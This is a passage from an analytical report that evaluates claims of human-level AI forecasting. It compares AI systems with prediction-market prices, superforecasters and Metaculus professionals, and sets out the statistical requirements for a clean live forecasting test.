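### Weak models and thin crowds

Tiwari and colleagues ran the largest combination test, on 4,974 questions. They used four freely downloadable models, including gpt-oss-120b, without access to search or the crowd forecast. They learned the combination weights in date order, using only questions that had already resolved, and let the weights differ between sources. They also recalibrated the crowd forecast first, so that correcting a general bias, such as overpricing long shots, would not count as a contribution from the models.

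On its own, the best model scored 0.0946, about 25% worse than the recalibrated outside forecast at 0.0757. Adding the models to that forecast improved its score to 0.0732, a gain of 3.35% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%) that a tester looking only at standalone scores would have missed.

The gain depended heavily on whose forecast the models were improving.

| Source | Questions | Outside forecast alone | With the models | Improvement |
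|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 | 0.6% |
| Manifold | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 | 5.1% |
| Crowd questions from ForecastBench | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0552 | 5.2% |
| INFER, a forecasting platform | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 | 6.7% |

Polymarket is the only one of the four platforms where people trade solely for real money, and the gain there could easily be zero. On the remaining 520 questions, which had no crowd forecast, the models improved on statistical forecasts.

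The same pattern appeared within sources. The models together had a weight of 0.20 on the quarter of questions with the fewest traders or forecasters, and 0.03 on the busiest quarter. Tiwari and colleagues present this only as an association, and a busy market isn't necessarily accurate. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if a large number of traders with money at stake notice things that a few dozen amateurs miss.

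A model without search could add something to the forecasts of a crowd that reads the news, which is somewhat surprising. Such models may supply a sense of how often events of a given kind happen. They may also have seen some outcomes, because the forecasts were backtests. Every question had a forecast date at least 31 days after the model's stated knowledge cutoff, but a stated cutoff doesn't guarantee that the model saw nothing later. On 1,173 later questions that Tiwari and colleagues had set aside, the gain was 0.0023, close to the original 0.0025, but its interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049, so there were too few questions to confirm the result.

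When the models saw the crowd forecast before answering, the value they added fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. A model that has seen the price tends to stay near it, so it contributes less. To improve a price, it seems better to get the model's forecast without showing it the price, and then combine the two.

Nothing here suggests that models without search rival a market. Douven compared each of 15 such models with the Manifold price from the first day of the month in which the model's knowledge ended, so the market had no advantage from later news. The models' Brier scores were still 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the price's, even though some models had probably seen some of the outcomes in training. When Douven trained a program to combine the models' forecasts, it gave the most weight to models whose errors differed from the others', almost regardless of their accuracy. He didn't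 combine the forecasts with the price, so his results don't show whether they could have improved it.

Many studies have no market price to compare with. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models questions from Polymarket without access to search. On about 1,500 recent questions, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), while a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency of "yes" scored about 0.216. This shows that the models can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Li, Li and Cong acknowledge that they have no market baseline, so their results don't show whether Claude's forecasts would tell a Polymarket trader anything the price does not.

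### Testing 527 ForecastBench entries against the price

ForecastBench's tournament score is the edge formula with the market price on the due date as m. In August 2026, Dominus applied it to 423,396 resolved forecasts from the benchmark's public files, in a post that explains the method and links to the code. For each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, Dominus resampled the questions at random 2,000 times to see how far chance could move the average edge.

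By this test, 442 of the 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, an entry exactly as good as the market would have a 2.5% chance of seeming significantly better under an ordinary 95% interval, so about 13 of 527 such entries would seem to beat the market.

The correction also makes it very hard to show that an entry beat the market. To pass, any one of the 527 entries would need a result that chance produces less than about once in 10,000 tries. An entry with a useful edge could fail this test because too few of its questions have resolved. The finding that none beat the market therefore means only that none has been shown to beat it, while the finding about the 442 is much firmer.

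The test compares each forecast with the due-date price, but the entries were given the freeze value, which scores 0.0076 worse. An entry that trails the due-date price by 0.005 could therefore be among the 442 even though it improved on the price it was given. So Dominus isn't quite right to describe the 442 as worse than the price they were handed.

The two prices give two baselines on the Brier Index. In August 2026 the due-date price had an average squared error of 0.0769, so submitting it unchanged would have scored

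100 × (1 − √0.0769) ≈ 72.26.

Adding 0.0076 because the price in the prompt is older gives 70.93, the score for repeating that price. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than 70.93 and 239 scored no higher than 72.26. For entries with a search tool, 72.26 is the fairer baseline because they can look up the newer price. Dominus calls that score unreachable by copying, since no entry was shown the newer price.

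Two forecasters come close to a proven edge over the market. One is an entry from Cassi, an AI system that searches for news and combines several models' forecasts. The other is the median forecast of the superforecasters surveyed in July 2024.

| Forecaster | Average edge (negative is better) | 95% interval | Probability of such a result by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi, May 2026 entry | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
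| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

Dominus argues that these two should be read without the correction, because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This seems right for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the beginning, so nobody picked them for their result. They also beat a newer price than the one they had seen. But their record covers only 57 questions from one survey, so a few surprising outcomes could have decided it.

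The argument is weaker for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute named Cassi in its July announcement of parity because it had just ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute therefore chose it from hundreds of entries for doing well, largely on the same questions that Dominus then used to test it. The correction for many tests is meant for such cases, and to meet that strict standard Cassi would need roughly twice as many resolved questions with the same average edge.

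Cassi has also been scored so far only on questions that resolved within about three months, and early resolutions favour a forecaster who gives higher probabilities than the market to events that could happen at any time. Scoring Cassi on new questions would settle both doubts.

Even a proven edge over ForecastBench's market price could come from copying another crowd's price. Some of the benchmark's market questions come from Manifold, where people bet play money. If Polymarket or Kalshi has a market on the same event, an entry could beat the Manifold price by copying the better price from there. Comparing the edge on Polymarket questions with the edge on the rest would help show whether this happens. Tiwari and colleagues' results suggest that the edge on Polymarket questions would be much smaller.

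### Interest-rate decisions

The Financial Times ran a backtest comparing how well an AI forecasting system, the market and superforecasters predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* summarises the test, though the company has an interest in the outcome. The test started with the November 2024 decision and included controls on the model's knowledge cutoff. The AI system did about as well as the market. Good Judgment quotes the newspaper as concluding that the system "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs".

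The system's explanations suggest why its accuracy matched the market's. Its explanation for the April 2026 meeting describes heavy reliance on market-based trackers. The one from a week before the September 2025 meeting lists Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a website that converts futures prices into probabilities, as starting points. A forecaster that follows the price closely necessarily has an edge near zero, so we can learn very little from this result about how well the system could forecast on its own.

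There is also little room to beat the market on these questions. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in which Kalshi's central forecast matched every Federal Reserve decision in the period examined, including the cut of half a percentage point in September 2024 that surprised many other forecasters. A market that always favours the right outcome can still give it too low a probability, and Good Judgment sees the superforecasters' advantage there. In September 2025 they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was below 90% before it moved up.

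If the market was at 92%, their advantage on that question was 0.08², or 0.0064. By the halfway rule, going from 92% to 100% is a good decision only if the true chance is above 96%, and one cut cannot show that it was. A longer record is better evidence, and Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes an earlier Financial Times analysis that found superforecasters 30% more accurate than futures markets on the Federal Reserve's decisions in 2024 and 2025. But the Federal Reserve has only eight scheduled meetings a year, and the 13 from November 2024 to April 2026 are too few to rank three forecasters that nearly always agree.

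### Trading profits as evidence

If a forecaster really knows more than the market, it should be able to make money there. Suppose it buys p − m contracts at price m, or bets against the event when p is below m. Its profit is (p − m)(y − m), and rearranging the edge formula gives

profit = ½ × [(p − m)² + (m − y)² − (p − y)²].

The last two terms together are the forecaster's advantage over the price in squared error. The first term is the squared distance between the forecast and the price, which is never negative. A forecaster can therefore profit with a worse score than the market, as long as the gap between the two scores is smaller than that squared distance. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for any scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts, and also subtracts the cost of pushing up the price while buying.

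In one of their examples, the market price is 50%, the forecast is 90% and the true chance is 60%. The forecaster is badly overconfident, and its expected Brier score is 0.33, worse than the market's 0.25. But it still makes money, because it pays 50 cents for contracts that are worth 60 cents on average.

The average profit in the formula is C, which also determines whether a model should get a positive weight in a mixture. Steady profit before trading costs from bets sized this way therefore shows, as the combination test does, that the forecaster's disagreements with the price contain information, but not that the forecaster is more accurate than the price.

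Betting losses are equally ambiguous evidence of forecasting skill. Gu and colleagues show that when there are three or more possible outcomes, a forecaster with a better score than the market can still lose money under popular betting rules, such as backing whichever outcome looks most underpriced. They also cite a leaderboard on which every AI agent lost money, even though several had better scores than the market.

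Traders can also profit without forecasting. If the contracts on all the possible outcomes of an event together cost less than $1, a trader can buy one of each and collect $1 whatever happens. A program can profit from speed by reading a news report and trading on it seconds before everyone else. A benchmark that compares a day's forecasts with a day's prices would not measure the first skill and would barely measure the second.

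The most striking reports of profit come from company founders. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that one founder claimed to have turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months with an AI forecaster, and that another claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. The blogger believes both claims but says the stock-market result could be luck.

Luck is a poor explanation for the Kalshi result if the account is accurate. The money grew about 57,000-fold, and in a market with fair prices, no betting strategy has more than a 1-in-57,000 chance of achieving that without new deposits. Among a few hundred thousand traders, luck would be expected to produce several such winners at most, and most people don't bet recklessly enough to come near that limit. However, bloggers rarely hear from traders who lost their $35, and nobody outside the company appears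 to have audited the trades.

If the profits are real, Astral Codex Ten offers an explanation that doesn't require the AI to forecast better than the best humans. A person can take hours to find a mispriced market and work out what to bet, and the opportunity may be worth only a few thousand dollars. A program can do this for hundreds of markets every week. The founder didn't expect to repeat the profits, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and rival bots were competing for the rest. Such profits would come mainly from neglected markets, where Tiwari and colleagues found that even weak models improve on the crowd.

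## Do the claims of human-level forecasting survive these checks?

Whether a model forecasts at human level depends on which people it is compared with and how their forecasts are combined. On ForecastBench's 498 questions from July 2024, the public's median forecast scored 0.1451 and the superforecasters' scored 0.1110, according to Alur and colleagues (lower is better). OpenAI's o3, an ordinary commercial model, scored 0.1221, which is better than the public's median but worse than the superforecasters'. Averaging the public's forecasts instead of taking the median gives a score of 0.1586.

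FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, from September 2024, proposed that a "superhuman" forecaster should consistently beat the crowd forecast on a large random sample of questions from a good platform. A reader objected that the crowd forecast is better than almost any individual's. FutureSearch agreed that the standard was high, but replied that a few people meet it and that the researchers under review had chosen this comparison themselves.

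### The claims of 2024

Halawi and colleagues made the most careful of the early claims. They wrote that their system "nears the crowd aggregate of competitive forecasters" and sometimes surpasses it. In a backtest, the system scored 0.179, against 0.149 for the crowd. FutureSearch considered their paper the best of the four it reviewed but found the title misleading, because Halawi and colleagues call a difference of more than 0.02 large and their system trailed the crowd by 0.03.

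Schoenegger and colleagues, in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), took the median forecast of twelve language models on 31 questions and concluded that it was not statistically different from a human crowd's. The questions came from a Metaculus tournament that was still running, so the outcomes could not leak. FutureSearch objected that the sample was tiny and that nine of the twelve models had no access to news. A Metaculus review, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), wrongly cites FutureSearch as having flagged temporal leakage in the study.

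The main weakness is that Schoenegger and colleagues counted two forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The human crowd scored 0.19, so any score up to 0.271 would have counted as equivalent, including the 0.25 earned by a program that always forecasts 50%. FutureSearch points out that the same margin would make superforecasters equivalent to ordinary participants on a forecasting site (0.146 against 0.195). A much narrower margin would have been hard to use with only 31 questions. If the difference between two forecasters' squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, the 95% interval for the average difference extends about 0.07 either way. *Forecasting with LLMs*, which compares this study with that of Halawi and colleagues, notes that only Schoenegger and colleagues registered their analyses in advance. However, they did not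 register the equivalence test.

Hsieh, Fu and Chen (2024), in *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting*, compared their system with Manifold prices from 15 April 2024. According to FutureSearch, the system made its forecasts on a later, unspecified date and relied on Google's date filter to exclude news published in between. The human baseline was probably also weak, because the questions all resolved within two weeks and many would have had few traders.

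*Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), from the Center for AI Safety, claimed that a bot built on GPT-4o "performs better than experienced human forecasters". In a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, the bot scored 0.0934 and the crowd scored 0.0952, where lower is better. But only the bot's forecasts had been statistically recalibrated. Before that, the bot scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. FutureSearch suggests asking whether the bot would still win if both sides got the same correction.

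The bot's lead of 0.0018 amounts to a difference of about 0.32 in total squared error over 177 questions. One leaked answer could account for the whole lead if the bot would otherwise have given a 44% chance to an event that happened.

Leaks were also likely. The bot limited its searches by date, but a commenter quoted in *AI forecasting bots incoming* pointed out that if Israel had attacked Iran, search engines would afterwards favour the articles that had predicted it. Danny Halawi, the lead author of the earlier study, ran the bot's code on 324 other questions and reported that the result did not hold. He also doubted the knowledge cutoff that Phan and colleagues had assumed for the model.

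FutureSearch, one of the critics, also made a mistake. It first wrote that Phan and colleagues had compared the bot with five randomly chosen human forecasters, but withdrew the claim after readers showed that it had misread the report. It also discloses a stake in the question, since simple superhuman bots would make much of its own work obsolete.

### AIA Forecaster and the superforecasters

Alur and colleagues compared AIA Forecaster with superforecasters, a harder standard than the Metaculus crowd. In their backtest on the 498 ForecastBench questions, the system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters' median scored 0.1110. On an updated version of the benchmark with 602 questions, the scores were 0.1099 and 0.1152. Alur and colleagues call the system and the superforecasters statistically indistinguishable, and describe their work as the first that "verifiably achieves expert-level forecasting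 at scale".

Suppose the system was really only as good as the superforecasters, and leaks revealed some answers completely. The share of questions needed to produce its lead would be

(0.1110 − 0.1076) / 0.1110 ≈ 3.1%,

or about 15 of the 498. If the leaks were on harder questions, where the system would otherwise have scored 0.25, seven would be enough.

The leak audit found less than this. In the harsher of its two checks, assigning 50% to heavily flagged questions worsened the score by 0.0007, a fifth of the lead. For leaks to explain the rest, those the audit missed would have to have improved the score by about four times as much as those it caught. That is possible, because the judge missed more than a third of the leaks in the hand-checked sample. But the missed leaks would have to be unusually helpful, so leakage probably doesn't explain the whole lead.

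Recalibration affects this result more than leaks seem to, based on the audit. Without it, a simple average of the system's forecasts scored 0.1140, worse than the superforecasters. Unlike Phan and colleagues, Alur and colleagues also applied the same kind of correction to the human forecasts, and their system stayed ahead even at the correction strength that gave the superforecasters their best score. They took the setting for their own system from earlier research instead of fitting it to the test, but they tried several correction methods on these same questions. When they fitted the chosen method to the question set of Halawi and colleagues instead, the system scored 0.1104, and its lead over the uncorrected superforecasters almost disappeared.

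Seeing market prices also improved the system's score on the 76 market questions by 0.010, to 0.075. If the overall result comes from runs that showed the price, hiding it would have worsened the overall score by about 0.0015, nearly half the lead. The superforecasters also saw prices, and scored 0.074 on those questions, so the comparison isn't unfair to them, but it is a comparison of forecasts made with access to prices.

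Even without leaks, 498 questions are too few to settle such a small difference. If the gap in squared error has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, the 95% interval is about 0.013 either way, nearly four times the observed lead. The system could be somewhat better than the superforecasters or more than 5% worse. *AI forecasting in 2026* calls this the best-supported parity claim based on a backtest, but does not consider it conclusive. Alur and colleagues also ran a small live test, but it compared the system with market prices and included no superforecasters.

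### The July 2026 announcement

The Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had "likely reached parity" with superforecasters. Its tests are live, so this claim is not open to the same doubts about leaked outcomes. For each leading system, the institute tested the hypothesis that the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

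A p-value of 0.14 means that if the two sides were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 14% of the time. That is too often to reject equal accuracy, but it is hardly evidence for it. The superforecasters still ranked first in the overall table the institute published with its announcement. Cassi's result is much closer to what we would expect if it were as accurate as the superforecasters.

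Cassi was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, and Dominus calculated in August that it led them by one Brier Index point. On dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. The institute considers such early rankings fairly stable, though Good Judgment had seen three of four Google DeepMind models fall back below the superforecasters between March and April.

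One of the institute's main caveats is that comparing human forecasts from 2024 with forecasts on newer questions requires a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. Another is that the intervals overlap so much that the results fit parity with humans better than superiority.

Good Judgment, which has a commercial stake in the answer, replied in *Not So Fast* that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays frozen in July 2024. The AI systems answered different questions from the human forecasters, so the result depends on the difficulty adjustment. Age alone doesn't make the 2024 forecasts less accurate, but a frozen baseline can't show how well superforecasters would do now that they can use AI themselves. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study of 991 people whose accuracy improved by 24–28% with help from GPT-4 Turbo, a model that is now very old.

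Good Judgment's objection to the working conditions is stronger. The superforecasters answered many questions under time pressure, mostly alone and with little updating. About eight people answered each question. Good Judgment normally uses at least 16, who discuss the question, challenge one another and revise their forecasts. It cites a large randomised trial in which teams consistently beat individuals. Matching the 2024 group therefore doesn't show that an AI system would match such a team.

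But the comparison also favors the humans in one way. A commenter on Bastani and colleagues' announcement of an earlier ForecastBench update called it unfair to compare one model with the median of a crowd, since combining forecasts usually improves them. Combining forecasts helped the superforecasters against single models, but it is less of an advantage against Cassi, which also combines several models.

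Good Judgment also argues that some market questions are really data questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. But a sports database can only answer that question after the tournament, just as an official count can only settle an election after the vote. The more serious worry is still that the leading systems may mostly repeat market prices, since none has proved better than the market price on the due date.

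The institute does not appear to have published any results from its planned autumn survey of superforecasters by early December. In November, Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance", but his ForecastBench evidence was still the July announcement.

### Bots and professionals on the same questions

Metaculus's comparison doesn't require such extrapolation, because its bots and professionals answer the same live questions. A negative head-to-head score means the professionals did better.

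| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, for instance 66% instead of 80%. A score of −1.25 means a probability about 1% lower. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found the professionals ahead with a p-value of 0.00001. Neither 2026 result is statistically significant.

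The summer result comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Its interval in the table is calculated from his p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 for an average of −0.26. The summer average is closer to zero than the spring one, but it is weaker evidence of equality because its uncertainty is nearly twice as large. Wilson finds no significant change between the two seasons.

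A test may find no difference because it is too small to detect one. With the spring season's 99 questions, the professionals' lead needed to be about 3.6 points to be significant at the 95% level. A lead of 1.25 points would need about 830 questions to be significant, or more than eight such seasons. If the two 2026 seasons are comparable, pooling them gives an average of about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1, so the bots could be slightly better than the professionals or noticeably worse.

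To show that two forecasters are equal for practical purposes, a tester has to choose the largest difference that wouldn't matter, preferably before seeing the results, and then show that the whole interval falls within that limit. With a limit of five points, the spring result would pass and the summer result would fail, while a limit of three would fail both. Schoenegger and colleagues used a test of this kind, but their limit was so wide that passing meant little. Metaculus warns against treating its spring result as a tie.

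The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, which would happen less than once in a hundred seasons if each question were a coin toss. But the bots tended to win by larger margins, so the spring average doesn't show how often each team won. The professionals may have been more confident, which gains a little on most questions and loses a lot on a few. Or the bots may have been better at avoiding large mistakes. The bots trailed by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and led by 3.5 on numeric ones, but those samples are even smaller.

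These near-ties came from the combined team of ten bots, not from any single AI system. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually, professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer. In summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The bots improved quickly between the two seasons, but it is not yet clear that one good bot forecasts as well as one good professional.

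Metaculus also has a commercial interest in human forecasting, since it offers the services of its professional forecasters, but its results came to go against that interest. As late as May 2026, *AI forecasting in 2026* reported that the professionals led "by a large margin" in each comparison, and projected that simple bots with a single prompt would catch up around June 2027. Good Judgment repeated the "large margin" in its July reply, but the spring results, published in September, made that description out of date.

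### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest for both humans and bots. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten concluded that humans and AIs were in "a statistical dead heat". But the contest had only about fifty questions, too few to show either that humans and AIs were equally good or that the two human winners were better.

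On 20 August, with the summer Cup still under way, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. The leading bot, laertes, had 661 points, and the best human had 621. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports these standings as a sign that AI is close to top human performance. A year earlier, he had argued that it was not. He works with Preseen, but he is cautious about the Cup and compares its results to exhibition matches. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

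Cup rankings can also overstate a bot's skill because many human entrants answer only a few questions. In spring 2026, Metaculus's own bot, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd of 1,130, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions, in the lower half. In summer 2025, an earlier Metaculus bot came 37th of 551 overall and 37th of 51 active forecasters. These were simple bots, and the specialised systems did better. But the leading bot in any contest is the best of many, so some of its margin is probably luck.

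### What leakage could overturn

Leaked news usually helps the AI, so it can't explain results in which the AI lost. Halawi and colleagues' system trailed the crowd in a backtest that included some questions whose answers had been given away. Correcting for those questions would probably widen the gap. Leaks can't explain the bots' heavy defeats in 2025 either.

Small leads in backtests are the most vulnerable to leakage. Full disclosure of about 2% of the answers would account for the lead that Phan and colleagues reported, and about 3% would account for AIA Forecaster's lead over superforecasters. AIA Forecaster's lead over the public's median forecast is larger, at 0.0375. If the system were no better than that forecast, producing this lead would take leaks on about 26% of the questions, or nearly 130 of the 498. ForecastBench's live results also suggest that AI systems can outperform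 the public. By October 2025, the public's median forecast had fallen to 22nd place on the leaderboard, from second a year earlier.

The near-parity of 2026 comes from live tests, so leaked outcomes are a poor explanation for it. Access to crowd forecasts is a better one, particularly for Cassi's lead on ForecastBench's market questions, but it can't explain the AI systems' results on dataset questions, which have no market price. In the Metaculus tournaments, bots could already look up forecasts on other sites in 2025, when they lost by 20 points, so access alone doesn't account for the improvement since then. Better search may have helped them find more of those forecasts, however. The two teams are now about a point apart, so even a small benefit from copying could decide which is ahead.

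## What does a clean test on future events require?

A live test prevents a model from seeing the outcomes, but the live results so far are still open to doubt because models may have copied market prices, one side may have had newer information, the human forecasts may have been out of date, and the samples may have been too small. A tester can address most of these problems in the design. Suppose a tester wants to find out in 2027 whether an AI system forecasts better than a panel of experts, and whether either improves on the market price.

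### Before the first forecast

The tester first records every question, its deadline, the source that will settle it and the conditions for annulling it in a list that nobody can change. This stops anyone from dropping or reinterpreting awkward questions once results come in. The tester scores each question only after its deadline, even if the event happens sooner, so that early "yes" answers don't dominate the first results.

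The next step is to check that no answer is already public. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) found in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that language models without web search proposed questions such as whether a space mission would happen by the end of 2025, even though its operators had already postponed it to 2026. So they had agents search the web while writing each question. Other agents checked whether the question was worth asking, had a clear answer and could be settled online. These checks, and the removal of duplicates, cut 14,073 drafts to 1,499 questions. Human experts who rated a sample of 149 still called 17% trivial or uninteresting and 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed, so a person should read the final list.

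The system also makes a quick forecast for each question to catch trivial ones. A forecast of 99% may also mean that somebody has already published the answer, so this check is worth repeating just before forecasting starts.

### The forecasting window

A clean test requires every forecaster, human or AI, to submit in the same short window, because those who answer later can use more recent news. The tester's server records the time of each submission. Each question needs its own window, because no human panel could answer a thousand questions in an afternoon. In spring 2026, Metaculus opened a new question to bots every two hours and closed it after an hour and a half. People can begin their research days earlier, as long as they confirm or revise their forecasts during the window.

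Even a test without people can let in later information. Bosse and colleagues gathered most of their evidence on 21–23 October 2025 but repeated failed searches on 27 October, when there was more news to find. They saved the evidence and let models forecast from it later, so they could add Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released after the research had finished. But a forecast by a later model risks memory leakage, as in a backtest. For a clean live result, the model has to give its probability during the window.

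Each entrant submits a fixed system before the first window, including the model version, prompts and search settings. Fixing the system prevents a score from mixing several versions and makes it harder for a person to step in on difficult questions. Published descriptions often lack the detail this requires. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of 12 benchmark papers in which some left out the software around the model, and none of the eight papers about agents reported running costs. Entrants also need practice questions before they submit, because any bugs in the system will stay there during the test. Metaculus mentions a bot that lost 80 points on one question because of a mistake with units.

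The tester also logs every search and saves the full text of every page that a system reads, not just its address, because the page may change. The tester can then look through the saved text for betting odds or answers that the first check missed.

Each system forecasts every question twice, in separate sessions, once with the market price in the prompt and once with the price hidden and the market sites blocked. The tester checks the logs for hidden-price runs that found a price anyway. The tester also records the market price at the moment of each forecast and scores it, unchanged, as a competing forecast. The timing matters because an older price would make the market too easy to beat and a newer one too hard.

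### A current human panel

The panel has to forecast the same questions as the AI systems, in the same windows. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment asks for a new competition with regular updates, several question formats, a range of time horizons and topics that decision-makers nominate. It also wants the forecasts shown on an open dashboard, which would let AI systems copy the panel unless the organisers withhold each forecast until its window closes.

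Giving the AI agent and the human panel the same deadline and sources is fairer than giving them the same number of hours, since an agent can read a hundred pages in minutes. The tester should report the hours and money each side spent, and must also decide whether panelists may use AI. If they may, the test measures how much AI helps people forecast, and a win for the panel would not show that people forecast better than the agent on their own.

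### How many questions?

When two forecasters answer the same questions, the tester subtracts one Brier score from the other on each question and averages the differences. The number of independent questions required is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²,

where d is the smallest average difference the test should detect and s is the standard deviation of the differences across questions. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that if the true difference is d, four out of five such tests will find it. For d = 0.01 and s = 0.10, the answer is 7.84 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 784 questions.

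The number of questions needed depends heavily on s, which is small when the forecasters mostly agree. The interval that Dominus calculated for the superforecasters against the market price implies an s of about 0.065, so 330 questions would be enough. AIA Forecaster differed much more from the price in its 2025 live test, where s was about 0.16, so 2,000 questions would be needed. A small pilot can estimate s before the tester sets the size of the main test. If s is 0.10, a test on the 99 questions that Metaculus's bots and professionals shared in spring 2026 could reliably detect only a difference of 0.028 or more.

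These figures assume that each question brings separate luck. If questions come in groups of m, and the score differences within a group have correlation r, the tester must multiply n by

1 + (m − 1) × r.

Groups of five with a correlation of 0.2 give a factor of 1.8 and raise the requirement from 784 to about 1,410.

The problem is much worse in large groups. Of the 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues generated, 121 concerned diplomacy over the war in Gaza. If their correlation were also 0.2, the factor would be 25, and all 121 would be worth about five independent questions. At that correlation, no group can be worth more than five, however large. Bosse and colleagues checked pairs of questions within each topic and found that 70% concerned completely different events or organisations. Such pairs are not rewordings of one question, but one collapsed ceasefire could still decide questions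 about prisoner exchanges, aid deliveries and a donor conference. Adding questions on new topics therefore helps more than adding questions on a topic already covered.

Large samples take a lot of a human panel's time. At 20 minutes a question, each panelist would need 470 hours to answer 1,410 questions. The tester could compare the AI system with the crowd price on the full set and with people on a random third, but the human comparison could detect only differences of about 0.017 or more.

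### Contests and lucky winners

Honest probabilities earn the best Brier score on average, but they don't necessarily give a forecaster the best chance of winning a contest. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a series of coin flips. A hidden fair coin first decides whether every later flip has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads, so the honest forecast for each flip before the series begins is 50%. The paper uses logarithmic scores, but expected Brier scores rank the forecasts in the same order.

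| Forecast of heads on every flip | If the coins favour heads | If the coins favour tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |

The honest forecaster scores best on average, but over a long series one of the two gamblers will nearly always be ahead.

The outcome of a presidential election can affect the answers to many questions at once. In September 2024, a forecaster answering many questions about American politics in 2025 could have treated one candidate's victory as certain and had about an even chance of an excellent score. The winner of a 2022 contest admitted to choosing answers to "maximize my probability of winning". Paleka and colleagues doubt that current models gamble so coherently, but a biased system can also win without any intent to gamble. If a hundred systems lean in different directions,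 the winner will probably be one whose leanings happened to match that year's events.

The remedy is to repeat the test over several separate periods, changing the forecast dates as well as the resolution dates. If two sets of questions both open before an election, the same unknown result can affect the scores on both. A gambler who wins half the time has a one-in-sixteen chance of winning four separate periods in a row. Organisers can also pay prizes in proportion to how much each entrant beats the crowd price, which removes the extra reward for finishing first.

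Entering many systems makes it more likely that one will score well by luck, even if every forecast is honest. With 250 questions and s at 0.10, the standard error of an average difference is 0.0063. If ten entries are equally good and their luck is independent, the best will score about 0.01 better than their shared true level on average. Versions of one system share much of their luck, which reduces the effect. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters object that AI teams get several attempts while the human scores come from a single one.

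Short records add to the problem. In the spring 2026 contest, two bots that had answered only 51 and 137 of the 297 questions had average scores good enough for the top five. Metaculus ranks bots by total points so that a bot can't win with a few lucky answers. Even among the top ten, the averages were too close to tell the bots apart.

The simplest safeguard is for each team to name one main entry in advance. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allows one prize-eligible bot per user, although two bots with the company name Preseen finished in the spring top five. If teams don't name a main entry, the tester must require stronger evidence. With ten entries, this can be done by dividing the 5% significance level by ten, which raises the required sample from 784 to about 1,330. The tester then needs to know how many entries each team made, but ForecastBench lists some entries under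 anonymous names.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Bosse and colleagues used three agents built on Gemini 3 Pro to settle each question, and an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 stepped in when they disagreed. A human expert then checked 100 randomly chosen questions. The system had recorded the opposite of the true answer on two and failed to annul two others, which implies an error rate between about 2% and 10%. It annulled only five of the 1,499 questions, while the expert annulled three of the 100. In one of those three, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. In the other two, the permitted sources never published the figure.

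Recording outcomes backwards penalizes confident forecasts. Suppose events happen 98% of the time and the tester reverses 2% of the outcomes at random. The records will then show the events happening 96.1% of the time, so a forecaster who says 95% will score better than one who correctly says 98%.

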